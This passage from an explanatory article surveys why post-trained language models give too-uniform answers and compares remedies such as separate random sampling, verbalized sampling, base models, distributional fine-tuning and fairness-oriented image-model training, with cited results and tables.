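GPT-5.4 was clearly better than GPT-4o. It gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls, while a true random generator would give about 87. When asked for lists of 20 answers, no model was more than 0.05 from any target.

None of these six models is among the newest, and the difference between the two OpenAI models shows that one release can change the figures a lot. The finding that models describe distributions better than they sample from them looks more reliable, since it held for all six. A current model that can run code could avoid the sampling problem by calling a random number generator, if its developer or user tells it to.

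### Describing first, then drawing at random

The simplest remedy separates the two jobs:

1. The developer supplies the target shares, or the model describes them.
2. An ordinary program draws a random number and uses it to pick an answer.
3. The model writes the response, or the prompt for an image model, with that answer filled in.

Jang and colleagues tested the first two steps with GPT-4o's own descriptions of stated targets. The distances were 0.01 to 0.045, about what chance alone would produce in 200 draws. Nizam and Davis's image system is similar, but it rounds the shares instead of drawing at random.

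This works on new questions without any training. When the designer states the shares, this step adds almost no error, but when the model has to estimate public opinion, its errors carry through to the output, as the distance of 0.22 on OpinionQA shows. Nobody can check that estimate for a population that hasn't been surveyed.

The method also requires a list of possible answers, which is easy to write for a question about a road charge but impossible for short stories. Zhang and colleagues' version, verbalized sampling, handles open-ended requests by asking the model for several responses and a probability for each. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompting. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, and the gains were larger for more capable models.

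Asking for probabilities may add little if the user only wants variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for as many answers as possible. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling. The probabilities matter more when the user wants a particular distribution. Zhang and colleagues argue that a plain list tends towards equal shares among its items, while asking for probabilities gives something closer to the proportions the model learned in pretraining.

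For simulations that need a separate answer from every simulated person, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal details from call to call. This cut the distance on OpinionQA from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. It also brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, so the added variation wasn't just noise. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect.

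### Going back to the base model

If post-training causes most of the narrowing, a researcher could use a base model, which has had no post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Each model either answered in its own words as an individual respondent or directly estimated the percentage of respondents who gave each answer.

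| | Answering as individuals | Estimating the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.248 to 0.274 | 0.223 to 0.278 |
| Post-trained versions | 0.372 to 0.458 | 0.185 to 0.285 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

(Average total variation distance from the survey.)

Base models were much better at playing individuals, and post-trained models were mostly better at estimating. Both results are somewhat less impressive when compared with the last row, which shows that giving each of the four answers 25% would have done about as well as the base models, and much better than the post-trained models playing individuals. As with the country rankings in *Speak vs. Know*, a model can get a fairly good score just by spreading its answers out.

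The base models had still learned something about how people answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for answers near the right one on an ordered scale, where lower scores are better, they averaged 0.42 to 0.46, against 0.58 for equal shares. They also reproduced which groups disagree with each other, but shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, which would make simulated Democrats and Republicans seem further apart than real ones.

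Base models are a reasonable choice for survey simulation, where the goal is text that resembles a population's, but they make poor assistants because they don't reliably follow instructions. The leading companies also don't release the base versions of their best models.

### Fine-tuning on what people answered

A developer can also reverse the narrowing by training the model on examples that contain disagreement. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* reports how well such training carries over to new questions. A very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, was trained on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, with the real percentage of respondents who gave each answer.

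| Method | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for every question | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned model, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

(Wasserstein distances aren't comparable with the total variation distances above.)

Fine-tuning beat any single temperature, although one well-chosen temperature achieved more than half of fine-tuning's improvement. Choosing that temperature isn't feasible in practice, because it requires the real answers to the question being asked.

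Results were weaker on *Family Feud*, where the model has to generate the answers itself. The average total variation distance on unseen questions fell by only 0.07, to 0.67. After fine-tuning, the model still gave none of people's answers on about 20% of these questions, down from about 30%. It also lost its creative abilities, so a developer might not want to apply this training to a general assistant. On political topics, how well training on one topic carried over to another depended on how closely the two were related.

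A model can also start out too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measured the chance that two of a model's responses to the same prompt match, and divided it by the chance that two people's responses match. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. In the road-charge survey, two people have a 46% chance of giving the same answer, so a model that splits its answers 95/4/1 has a ratio of about 2, and one that gives equal shares has a ratio of about 0.7.

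On three opinion surveys, three of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested began with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four came close to 1 with enough fine-tuning data. For solutions to programming problems, they used the similarity of the programs instead of exact repeats. The models began on both sides of the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards it. The researchers also prove that the difference in the chance of a repeat can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's, so a model that fits the data well enough must have about the right variety.

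A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong distribution. If it swapped the two main opinions on the road charge, giving 30/60/10, its ratio would be 1 but its answers would be 0.3 from the public's. The proof also requires training data from the population the developer wants to match. On whether the benefit carries over to new surveys, Skobelev and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning one model on 1,000 survey records made its results more realistic on surveys left out of the training.

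### Training that protects variety

The remedies so far work around post-training or add a step after it, but others change post-training itself. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several of these, including DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid responses to the same request.

Springer and colleagues intervene earlier, by labeling pretraining documents with their topic and other features so that the model learns to write a label and then a matching text. Post-training then teaches the model how to respond to a label without changing how it chooses labels. Models trained this way lost about a sixth as much variety as models with ordinary fine-tuning. The method is expensive because it requires a new pretraining run. It also preserves the mix of topics in the pretraining documents,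 which is not the same as the mix of views in any population.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Training then maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. A second language model labels the perspective each response takes. In theory, this changes only the balance between perspectives, and training still favours the highest-reward responses within each one. In their tests, the method moved the model's responses on one cultural value closer to the target while raising the reward for another. This is the most direct way to train a model towards a declared target, but its success depends on how accurately the second model labels the responses.

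The same researchers give a reason to act during training instead of relying on users to ask for a different perspective. They trained three models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over the needs of the group. The models soon took that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, the models became worse at arguing the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Further training on that skill restored much of the lost ability and changed the default little. Users who want to choose their own perspective therefore depend on how the developer trained the default.

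### Fine-tuning an image model towards a target

Developers of image models can rewrite prompts, with the drawbacks described earlier, or change the model. Shen and colleagues do the latter in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2024), using what they call a distributional alignment loss. A loss normally grades one output at a time, and no single picture of a chief executive can be 10% female. Their loss grades a batch:

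1. The model draws a batch of pictures from the same prompt.
2. A classifier estimates the relevant attribute of each face, such as its gender.
3. The method assigns each picture a desired attribute, so that the assignments follow the target distribution and change as few pictures as possible.
4. The loss measures how far the classifier's estimates are from the assignments, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

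Suppose a batch of ten pictures shows nine men and one woman, and the target is equal shares. The method would leave the woman and five of the men alone and push the other four pictures towards women. With a target of 30% women, it would push only two.

Equal shares are therefore no easier for this method than any other percentage. In one example, Shen and colleagues aimed for 75% young and 25% old faces while also balancing gender and race. They reduced gender bias considerably by training just five added prompt tokens and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To cover other kinds of prompt, such as people playing sports, they added those prompts to the training. The method inherits the classifier's mistakes and can't handle attributes that a face doesn't show.

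### Which targets are cheap and which are costly

The most common answer is the easiest of the three to produce, because post-training tends to yield something like it unintentionally. But the result is the model's own most common answer, which in Parikh's census often differed from the public's. A developer who wants the public's most common answer has to look it up or ask the model to describe the distribution first.

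Equal shares are also easy to produce when someone can list the options, since a program can pick one at random without any statistics. Matching the population takes little more effort where good statistics exist, as they do for the sex of American firefighters. It becomes harder when nobody has surveyed the public on the question. The developer then has to rely on the model's own estimate or pay for survey data and fine-tune the model on it. The evidence that this training carries over to new questions comes mostly from small models and from questions similar to those in the training.

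Every target is harder to reach in ordinary conversation, because a user who asks for a story or advice doesn't list the options, and the software usually has no step for drawing a random number. Getting the right proportions there requires changing how the model is trained, and the methods for doing this are new. Reporting several views in one response avoids the difficulty, because models are good at describing views.

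A model that always gives one side of a contested question may do so because its developer decided on the most common answer, or because of a weak penalty, a slight preference among raters for familiar text, or training examples with one answer each. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted its models to give 42 when asked for a random number, and nobody at Anthropic wanted 47. GPT-4o's simulated survey respondents also changed their answers when the options came in a different order, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate policy on what they should say.

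A developer may still have intended its model's behaviour, but the outputs alone can't establish that. A stated target, together with results from running the same prompt many times, would be better evidence. Jang and colleagues point out that tests that run each question only once can't detect this failure, so a developer that runs only such tests may not know what distribution its model produces.
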